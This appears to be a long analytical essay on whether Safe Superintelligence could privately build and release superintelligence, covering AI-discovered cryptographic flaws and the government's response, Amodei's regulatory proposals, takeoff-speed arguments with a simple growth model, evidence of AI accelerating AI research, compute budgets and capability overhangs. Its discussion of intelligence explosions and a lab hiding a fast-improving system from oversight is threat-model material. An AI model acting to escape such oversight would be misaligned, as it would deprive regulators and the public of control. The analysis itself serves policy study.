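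On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) pointed out. The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

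Accounts differ on what else the government wanted. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei wrote that the Trump administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. On December 8, however, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the accounts of a pause.

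The labs gave their own version on December 5, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). It mentions no pause. The two companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those used internally, would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms.

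Anthropic had published much more freely in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. For the December findings, which did, the labs consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". Even so, the labs did not fully control the timing. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, and their own explanation followed three days later.

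Nobody has pointed to a law that obliged the labs to share the decision, but they had practical reasons to share it. They could not protect the country's banks and military networks by themselves, and the government could cause them problems if they tried to act alone. SSI would have the same reasons. A private lab can still choose when to tell the government about a dangerous capability, but after that it probably no longer controls when everyone else finds out.

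The government's influence began only when the labs reported what they had found. If SSI's researchers had made the same discovery, none of the three laws above would clearly have required them to tell anyone. A weakness in mathematics is not an incident under California's law unless it leads to serious harm, and SSI has no product whose launch would prompt a review. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It is not publicly known whether the government has examined SSI's models.

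A lab might not keep such a secret to itself for long, either. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could do the same. This is a reason to tell defenders quickly, and it supports the labs' position that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the discovery. It also makes it less likely that one lab will be alone in releasing a capability that everyone can reach through general progress in AI. SSI hopes to find an idea that its rivals would not find so easily.

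The episode supports state control less than it first appears to. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it can gain from a weakness that stays secret. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the people who knew which algorithms were affected were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. NIST, the civilian agency that sets encryption standards, had said almost nothing, and the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Bitcoin owners could not find out whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected. Government involvement got the warning out and helped owners of secret networks prepare, but the public still had to trust a small group of people who would not show their evidence.

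### Amodei's proposals for Congress

Amodei wants to replace such private arrangements with law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. He rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

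Unlike the European rules, these duties would apply even to a company with no product. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that a company would have to assess the risks every time it began training a new frontier model or put one to internal use. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could stop a model's training, internal use or release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes what happened to his own company in June.

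Under such a law, SSI could still refuse to sell anything, but it would have to show its unreleased systems to evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a related rule, which would cap the capability of any model a company uses to automate AI research. Either rule would apply when a straight shot is most dangerous, after the lab's unreleased AI has begun to build its own successor.

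Amodei's reason for wanting compulsion applies especially to SSI. Anthropic has long relied on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one lab adopts a good practice and the others copy it to win staff, customers and favourable coverage. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. SSI has no customers to lose, and recruits cannot easily compare its safety practices with other labs' because it does not publish them. Amodei concedes that one defector could put the public at risk even if most companies behave well.

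He is also a competitor, and his company has one of the strongest models in the world. A rule that slows every lab would help the current leaders stay ahead, and small labs might find it expensive to satisfy resident evaluators. Congress could reduce this bias by basing the strictest duties on what a system can do or how much a company spends. If it copied California's revenue test instead, SSI would again be exempt.

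Any such law might also face a court challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and advises legislators to build protections for speech into any licensing system regardless. The government could probably defend a ban on SSI using a dangerous model inside a data centre more easily than a ban on SSI announcing that the model exists.

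Congress is unlikely to pass the proposals soon. Terry (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. California's legislature could regulate SSI sooner by counting what a developer spends as well as what it earns.

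## Whether one small lab could get there first

Rules for unreleased superintelligence will matter to SSI only if it can build one. To release it alone, SSI would also have to finish well ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have far more people, chips and money. It could do that if it knew something they didn't, and if takeoff was too fast for them to find out in time. Sutskever is betting that SSI has such knowledge, but he doesn't expect takeoff to be that fast.

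### Four ways the race could go

A lab may be ahead because it has a private insight, such as a better way for machines to learn, or more *compute* (computing power). In either case, takeoff could be fast or slow.

| | Lead from a private insight | Lead from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | A small lab can finish before anyone copies its idea, and can choose when to release | The lab with the most chips finishes first |
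| Slow takeoff | A small lab leads for a while, until rivals find the idea and apply it with more chips | Several large labs finish close together |

The only case in which a small lab could clearly release superintelligence alone is a fast takeoff driven by insight. Suppose SSI discovers in January how to build a machine that learns as well as a person, and its rivals need another year to discover it. If SSI's system becomes superintelligent by June, its rivals will still be six months from having even the basic idea. If that progress takes five years instead, the rivals will have the idea for the last four and can use it on many more chips than SSI.

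Insights in AI have rarely stayed private for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, and SSI would give its rivals no such hint before releasing its system. Secrecy could protect SSI's idea for longer than four months if its researchers stay and its investors keep quiet.

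Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years is for the arrival of a system that learns as well as a person, not for the speed of takeoff after that. If he is right, SSI may have to protect its idea for many years. He also told Patel that several very powerful AIs would probably appear "roughly at the same time", that rivals would learn from a release that something different was possible, and that the labs would probably end up with similar technical approaches. These predictions describe a slow takeoff led by insight, in which SSI might be first but rivals would soon build similar systems.

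Patel doubted that the others would catch up. Sutskever had predicted that companies would specialise, because nobody would want to pay to learn a job that a competitor's AI had already mastered. Patel replied that this would happen only if many companies got the learner at about the same time. A company that got it first, he said, could put a copy to work in every job in the economy before the others began. Sutskever called this "a valid argument", but his intuition was still that competition would continue.

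Sutskever also complained that everyone in the field had been "locked into" one big idea, self-improving AI, because there were fewer ideas than companies, and he thought there was something better to build. Most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on self-improvement, so he is not counting on the process that would give SSI its best chance of finishing alone. When Patel asked what SSI would do differently from other labs, he described the company as "an attempt to be a voice and a participant", which a small lab could be in a slow takeoff without being first.

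### The argument over takeoff speed

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast takeoff in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument is a strong reason to think that progress could continue without people, but a weaker reason to think it would be fast, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

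In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, every gain adds to the effort, and growth speeds up unless improvement gets harder just as fast. Bostrom noted that leaders in past technology races were typically between a few months and a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. A takeoff to superintelligence that lasted days or weeks would be shorter than almost any such lead, so one project would probably finish before any other started its own.

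Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a tiny project could build superintelligence. Part of his evidence came from evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, but only humans have built rockets, so a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to ability. An AI could also rewrite its own code, whereas people cannot redesign their own brains. A few researchers in a basement might therefore find the last missing insight and build an AI that overtakes the rest of the world.

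Hanson replied that useful intelligence consists mostly of many separate skills, tools and pieces of knowledge, which thousands of organisations develop and trade with each other. To overtake the world, a small lab's machine would have to improve faster than everyone else's machines put together, and the lab would have to manage this without most of what others knew. He thought very fast growth was possible, but he expected much of the economy to share in it.

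In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that before anyone builds a machine that can do all of AI research, someone will build one that can do most of it a little worse. That earlier machine would already be very valuable, so large companies would invest heavily in it, leaving no sudden jump for a newcomer to exploit. Christiano expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one, which is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's basement scenario. He did not think the jump from chimpanzees to humans was a good guide, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, while AI companies select for useful abilities at every step.

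AI's development since then has fit Hanson's and Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's. The strongest systems have come from companies that spent billions on data and chips, and each was a somewhat better version of the one before. Sutskever disputes only part of this. He thinks today's methods "will go some distance and then peter out" because they lack a principle of learning that human brains already use. If he is right, a small team could still find the last insight Yudkowsky had in mind, but by then its rivals will own enormous data centres on which to use it.

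### How a lead grows or shrinks

A simple growth model separates the assumptions in this argument. Let *A* be the level of a lab's software, meaning how much useful AI work it gets from a fixed number of chips, and set *A* to 1 at the moment when AI takes over the lab's research. The growth rate of *A* is then

*g* = *g*₀ · *A*^(λ − β)

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones, so the research effort rises in proportion to *A*. The exponent λ measures the returns to that effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the pace of progress, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, since each doubling of *A* divides the pace by 2^β. Effort therefore contributes *A*^λ and difficulty *A*^(−β), and multiplying them gives the formula.

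Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is greater than β, the doublings get shorter and there is an intelligence explosion. If β is greater, progress continues but slows down. In the earlier example, each doubling took half as long as the last, so λ − β was 1.

Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 6 months, and a rival with the same chips and methods starts 3 months later. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the leader's first five doublings take about 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months, or about 17 months in total. When the rival starts, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good as the rival's. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, its software is 3.3 times as good.

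| λ = 1 and | Time for five doublings | Leader's advantage when the rival starts | Leader's advantage after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 17 months | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| β = 1 | 30 months | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| β = 1.25 | 44 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

The rival stays exactly 3 months behind in every row. A 3-month lead is a bigger advantage near the end of an explosion, when the leader's software doubles every few weeks, than when progress is slowing.

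The total amount of AI work a lab can do depends on its chips as well as its software, so a rival with 3.3 times as many chips would cancel the leader's whole advantage in the top row. Chips also affect the speed of research. Suppose a small lab starts with the same software as a large one but has a fifth of the chips. If λ is 1, its research effort is a fifth as large and its first doubling takes 30 months instead of 6. With β = 0.5, the large lab could start a year later and still complete its fifth doubling a month before the small lab completed its first. If λ is only 0.5, the small lab's first doubling takes about 13 months.

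The lab with the most research effort at the start therefore benefits most from an intelligence explosion, and a small lab can only get that lead through better software. SSI would need software about five times as good to match the research effort of a rival with five times its chips. That is possible if Sutskever has found a much more efficient way for AI to learn. People learn to drive in about ten hours of practice, which suggests such a method could exist. But a 20% improvement in software would not be enough, even if nobody ever copied it.

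Forethought estimated in 2025 that fully automated AI research would have about a 60% chance of compressing three years of progress at the recent pace into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing ten years into one. In the model, software progress speeds up if λ divided by β is more than 1. Forethought's central estimate of that ratio was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes the ratios of 2 and 0.8 in the top and bottom rows of the table. The range is wide because there is little data on how much past research effort improved AI software, and nobody has yet observed a lab where AI does all the work.

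### What AI had done for AI research by late 2026

The large labs have started to publish evidence from their own research teams. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. The figure measures hours, not the quality of the work. People still did nearly all of the high-level planning, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

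By October the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They did well at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the difficult coding tasks involved in serving models to users, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

AI's uneven skills limit how much it can speed up research as a whole. If AI makes half of a project instant and doesn't change the other half, the project still takes half as long as before. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents can't account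 for the whole increase.

METR, the evaluation organisation whose staff had earlier worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, its team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Extra compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the main weaknesses of the estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 times with other labs' models included, and relies largely on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR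 had found most informative.

A pseudonymous blogger suggested instead, in the 2024 discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because it was getting the benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models such as o1, and agents were then too weak to explain this. Anthropic's later speedup was about the same size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has evidence that fits this explanation. Three of the four capability measures it examined show acceleration, and a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models fits those three best. Reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

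That explanation weakens the evidence for an intelligence explosion but is good news for SSI. It would mean that one new training method doubled OpenAI's speed, and that a strong competitor took about a year to get the same gain, even after OpenAI had begun selling the results. A small lab with a comparable idea might have a lead of a year or more. But OpenAI was not a small lab, and it already had strong language models to apply the method to and plenty of chips to run it on.

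OpenAI's published data on pretraining loss are similarly ambiguous. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki proposed as a basis for common limits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. AI researchers might be responsible for the change, but the data don't establish this.

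But the timing also fits a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI may have solved its old problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used chips it already had. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the change, and that Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable, but still took the data as a sign that progress was accelerating.

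Broader measures of capability do not show the same sharp break. One reason may be that loss covers only part of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. METR has offered another hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The loss data are therefore better evidence of what a large lab can do with ideas and spare compute than of AI improving itself.

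Forecasters still disagree about how close a fast takeoff is. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July the figure was closer to 75%.

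In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. All of them now expected that, if nobody deliberately slowed down, an AI in 2027 would be able to replace a team of the world's best human AI researchers. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. This was a large change to base on one estimate whose most important evidence the public cannot see. They also warned that they had written the post in a hurry and that it might contain modelling errors.

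The researcher Ege Erdil is sceptical of such a rapid takeoff. He has long argued that AI progress needs experiments as well as thinking, so a lab that automated its researchers would soon lack enough chips for those experiments.

AI is very probably speeding up AI research at some of the large labs, though nobody knows whether the effect will build on itself. The gains have gone first to labs that own the strongest models and have the chips to run thousands of copies. If the AI Futures Project is right, a fast takeoff may happen inside Anthropic or OpenAI before SSI finishes its research. SSI has more time if Erdil is right, but chips would still limit it. The evidence from 2026 makes a fast takeoff more likely, but it doesn't make a small lab more likely to lead one.

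### Whether SSI has enough compute

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that SSI's compute for research was "really not that small". SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Its rivals had raised much more, but he said that they used a lot of their compute for *inference* (running finished models for customers) and that their products had other costs too. After these were subtracted, he said, the difference in what was left for research became "a lot smaller".

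Patel answered with public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. That was about twice the total SSI had raised since its founding. Sutskever did not dispute the figure. He said it mattered how the money was spent, and that other labs had to divide their compute among many more projects.

Both men could be right. If SSI had spent all of its $3 billion on compute over three years, it would have spent $1 billion a year, less than a fifth of OpenAI's experiment budget. But if OpenAI divided that budget equally among ten lines of research, each would get about $550 million, and SSI could spend nearly twice as much on a single idea. Sutskever's claim is plausible for an idea that larger labs are neglecting, but they could quickly outspend SSI on one they took seriously.

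Sutskever also argued that great ideas had not needed the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the work that introduced the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips from 2017. He guessed that those were equivalent to about two chips from 2025. He thought AI had returned to an "age of research" after five years of everyone scaling up the same approach, and that even a hundred times more scale would not transform the field.

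Patel pointed out that researchers came to rely on the transformer gradually, because it kept working as they gave it more compute. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would tell which was the next transformer and which would fail at scale. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to prove its approach to itself and to others. But he accepted that more compute helps build the best possible system, and that it becomes a major difference between labs once they all work the same way.

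So a small lab can afford to find an idea, but it may not be able to afford to turn that idea into superintelligence. SSI reached this second stage in July 2026, when it announced that its research was "worth scaling" and took money from Nvidia. Until then it had relied mainly on chips designed by Google, according to 卜's Chinese report on the deal, *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. SSI's compute is due to grow tenfold within a year, but neither SSI nor Nvidia has published the starting figure, so outsiders cannot compare the new total with rivals' compute.

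The money is easier to compare. FutureSearch calculated that SSI had raised $8 billion, but the total may be higher, because 智东西 reports that PitchBook's figure of $7 billion dates from before the Nvidia deal. If so, and if Nvidia did invest $5 billion, SSI has raised about $12 billion. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. That includes salaries as well as compute, but at that rate OpenAI would have spent more in one year than SSI has ever raised, and its spending has probably grown since.

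Sutskever's distinction between research and inference has also become less useful, because running models is now part of doing research. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day in August and $2,400 a day by October, at the prices customers pay. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. A company that bought chips to serve customers can move some of them to its own agents when that becomes the more valuable use, but SSI has no such chips to move.

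### Other labs that began without products

Several labs raised large sums before they had anything to sell, but few went long without selling something. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, spent four years on research and then sold itself to Google, which gave it money and computers. OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3 a year later. Anthropic raised about $700 million before it released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023.

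Thinking Machines Lab is the closest recent parallel to SSI. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised about $2 billion that year before it had a product. Within its first year, it started selling tools for customising other organisations' models. It made a deal with Nvidia in March 2026 that resembled SSI's, and released its first model in July, as 卜 reports.

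These labs did not all promise to stay out of the market, so their choices don't prove that SSI will break its promise. DeepMind remained mainly a research organisation for years and produced AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It could do this because its owner made money from advertising. A lab whose research becomes expensive needs customers, a rich parent company or very patient investors. SSI turned down Meta's offer to buy it and has no customers, so it depends on investors and will have to raise more in each round to keep up.

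### Whether SSI must rent its rivals' models

AI agents have given large labs another advantage that SSI could buy. If each of SSI's 50 employees used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, the bill for 250 working days would be $30 million. At the rate of OpenAI's heaviest users, it would be almost $290 million, which SSI can also afford.

The larger problem is secrecy. An agent that helps with SSI's research has to read its code and experimental results, and if the agent runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's computers, SSI must trust a competitor not to look. Both companies have also barred customers from using their models to build competing ones, though this may be hard to enforce for ordinary help with code. A supplier can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026 after the government's directive. A lab that had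 built its research around Fable 5 would have had to stop or switch to another model.

SSI could instead run open models on its own chips, where nobody else would see its work. Alexander estimated that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. That lag would matter little in a slow takeoff. In the growth model's slow case, with β = 1.25, a lab six months behind has agents about 70% as good as the leader's after the leader's fifth doubling. In the fast case, with β = 0.5, its agents are a seventh as good. Rivals may also withhold their best models for months, so even a lab that rents models from them would be behind.

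SSI could escape this problem by building a learner that does AI research itself. Sutskever's "superintelligent 15-year-old" would be well suited to this, since it could learn from SSI's own researchers without their work leaving the company. SSI would then need its rivals' models only until the learner was good enough, but its rivals' agents are most likely to find the same idea during that period.

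## Whether holding models back builds up a capability overhang

Critics of plans like SSI's object that if a lab keeps its system private until it is superintelligent, the system's abilities build up out of sight and take effect all at once. They call this an overhang, but people use the word for three things: computer chips that a better algorithm could use immediately, abilities of released models that hardly anyone uses, and the gap between a lab's private models and the best models the public has seen. A straight shot mainly widens this last gap, and only if the lab is ahead of its competitors.

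### Chips waiting for a better algorithm

In 2010 the researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone knew how to write the software. Computing would keep getting cheaper during the wait. Once the software existed, its owner could immediately run many copies, or run a few very fast. If the price of computing halved every two years and the software came ten years late, the same money would pay for 32 times as many copies. Bostrom discussed the same possibility in *Superintelligence* under the name *hardware overhang*.

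A hardware overhang can exist even if no chips are idle. A data centre that runs today's models all day could switch to a better algorithm, so if Sutskever is right about how much better machines could learn, the industry already has a large overhang. He told Patel that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to prove them, whereas now they have the computers and lack the ideas. He also said that neurons may do more computing than people think. If so, a machine that learned like a person might need much more hardware, which could make the overhang smaller.

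OpenAI, Google and others buy these chips to train models and serve customers, and they would do so whatever SSI did. But if SSI stays silent, rivals will learn later that their chips could do much more. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, an idea that SSI keeps to itself for two years will reach four times as many chips as it would have at the start.

In OpenAI's 2023 plan for AGI, Altman used the hardware overhang as an argument for starting early. He said takeoff would probably be slower if AGI came soon, because less spare computing power would have built up. An AI that arrives when chips are scarce cannot make many copies of itself until people build more factories and power stations, and they can use that time to find out what goes wrong. On this view, a ten-year pause in AI research would be dangerous if chipmakers carried on.

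The reply is that early releases bring investment forward. Nvidia sold about $15 billion of data-centre products in the financial year that ended in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and about $47.5 billion the year after. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman himself was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand global chip production. Such a plan is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep spare computing power low.

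Which side is right depends on how much sooner the releases make AGI arrive. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year with commercial AI but every two years without it. If commercial AI takes off in 2022 and leads to AGI in 2028, the stock will have grown 64-fold by then. Without commercial AI, AGI might have come in 2032, when the stock would have grown only 32-fold, so the early start would have made the overhang worse. But if AGI would otherwise have come in 2040, the stock would have grown 512-fold, and Altman would be right.

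His argument also works better for known methods than for new ones. A lab that keeps releasing models soon learns how much its current method gains from more chips and has a strong incentive to use them, but no lab can do this with a method nobody has discovered. If SSI's idea works, there will be a hardware overhang even though the other labs started early, and their commercial success will have made the overhang larger.

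### Abilities that nobody uses

In 2026 OpenAI used "capability overhang" for the gap between what its released models can do and what most people do with them. Mathematics provides an example. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, presented solutions that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had found. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices customers paid for an existing model. Once Astra came out in September, a mathematician could try it on a similar problem for a few hundred dollars, but would first have to think of doing so.

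Part of this gap may not reflect real ability. Sutskever told Patel that the economic impact of AI seemed "dramatically behind" its test results. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. If the comparison is fair, the test results overstate how useful the models would be to a business, and the overhang is smaller than it looks.

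SSI does not widen this gap while it releases no models. After a release, its learner might shrink the gap. Today an employee has to discover that a model can do a task, give it the right documents and check the result. A system that learned on the job would do much of this itself, and people would not have to become skilled at using it.

But customers also find abilities that developers did not know about, and SSI has no customers. Its 50 employees can try only a small part of what a general learner might be able to do. Even OpenAI, which employs mathematicians, wrote in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model's progress in mathematics had been faster than the company had expected. A straight shot therefore makes it more likely that a lab will release a system with important abilities that nobody, including the lab, has found.

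### What two years of silence would hide

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a post that Willison quoted, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that people at a leading lab usually know what the best AI can do "months before anyone else". This time the public found out almost as soon as OpenAI's own staff, many of whom were surprised. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI had no plans to release the model in the following months. A lab can therefore announce what its model can do without letting the public use it. Under SSI's plan, the public would neither know what the lab's best models can do nor be able to use them.

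The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for each model, gives a rough idea of how large the gap could become. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. A lab that kept pace with this trend but released nothing for 24 months would then reveal about 28 points of progress at once, whereas quarterly releases would add about 3.5 points each.

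OpenAI's o1-mini set the record in September 2024 with 137 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162 in June 2026. The public saw that rise of 26 points (before rounding) in twelve steps, the largest of which was six points. A jump of 28 points would be like going directly from o1-mini to a model slightly better than Fable 5.

The calculation assumes that the silent lab starts level with the best public model, improves at the same steady pace and keeps everything secret. If its pace doubled in the second year, it would reveal a gain of 42 points. If it improved at the pace of models before reasoning models, about 6 points a year, it would reveal a gain of only 12.

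It also measures the jump from the silent lab's own starting point. The world would not be comparing its system with a model from two years earlier, because other labs would have kept releasing theirs. What the public has missed is the distance between the silent lab's system and the best model anyone has released:

| Silent lab's position when it reveals its system | Distance from the best public model |
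|---|---|
| 12 months behind | 14 points below |
| Level | None |
| 6 months ahead | 7 points above |
| 24 months ahead | 28 points above |

So a lab that keeps its models private adds little to the overhang while it is behind. The better of Thinking Machines' first models scored 150 in July 2026, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 eleven months earlier and 12 points below Fable 5. If Thinking Machines had kept it private, the public would have missed little that other labs didn't already offer. If SSI catches up only around 2030, as FutureSearch expects, keeping its models private will add little general ability to the overhang before then.

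If the leading lab withholds its best model, the public has nothing as capable until a rival catches up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it held the record for almost a year. The best rival model that Epoch lists from 2023 scored 121, against GPT-4's 126. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4 private and its rivals had progressed as they did, the best public model at the end of 2023 would have been five points behind GPT-4, or about ten months of progress at the pace of that period.

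To hide 28 points, a lab would need a lead more than twice as long as GPT-4's, or its rivals would have to hold back their models too. Rivals might do that for safety or because a government told them to. SSI could then surprise everyone without being ahead of its rivals, but they could do the same.

A model with only a small lead on the index can also have a dangerous ability that other models lack. Epoch's table does not include Claude Mythos Preview, but if it would have scored about as high as Fable 5, a later model of the same class, then it was four points above the best public model, GPT-5.4 Pro, when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. By this estimate, OpenAI nearly closed the gap in general ability sixteen days later with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came within a point. The gap in hacking skills lasted five months, until GPT-6 Astra.

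The points don't correspond to fixed levels of usefulness or danger. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the scale is arbitrary, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests.

The index may be especially misleading for SSI, which wants its learner to be very good at learning from experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles with this skill. The index could therefore underrate SSI's learner, as perplexity could, and the public would then have missed a great deal that the table above does not count.

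### 722 manuscripts in one day

The closest real case so far is in mathematics. OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. By September 21, it had announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had kept the model's work private for less than six weeks, even counting from the first day of training.

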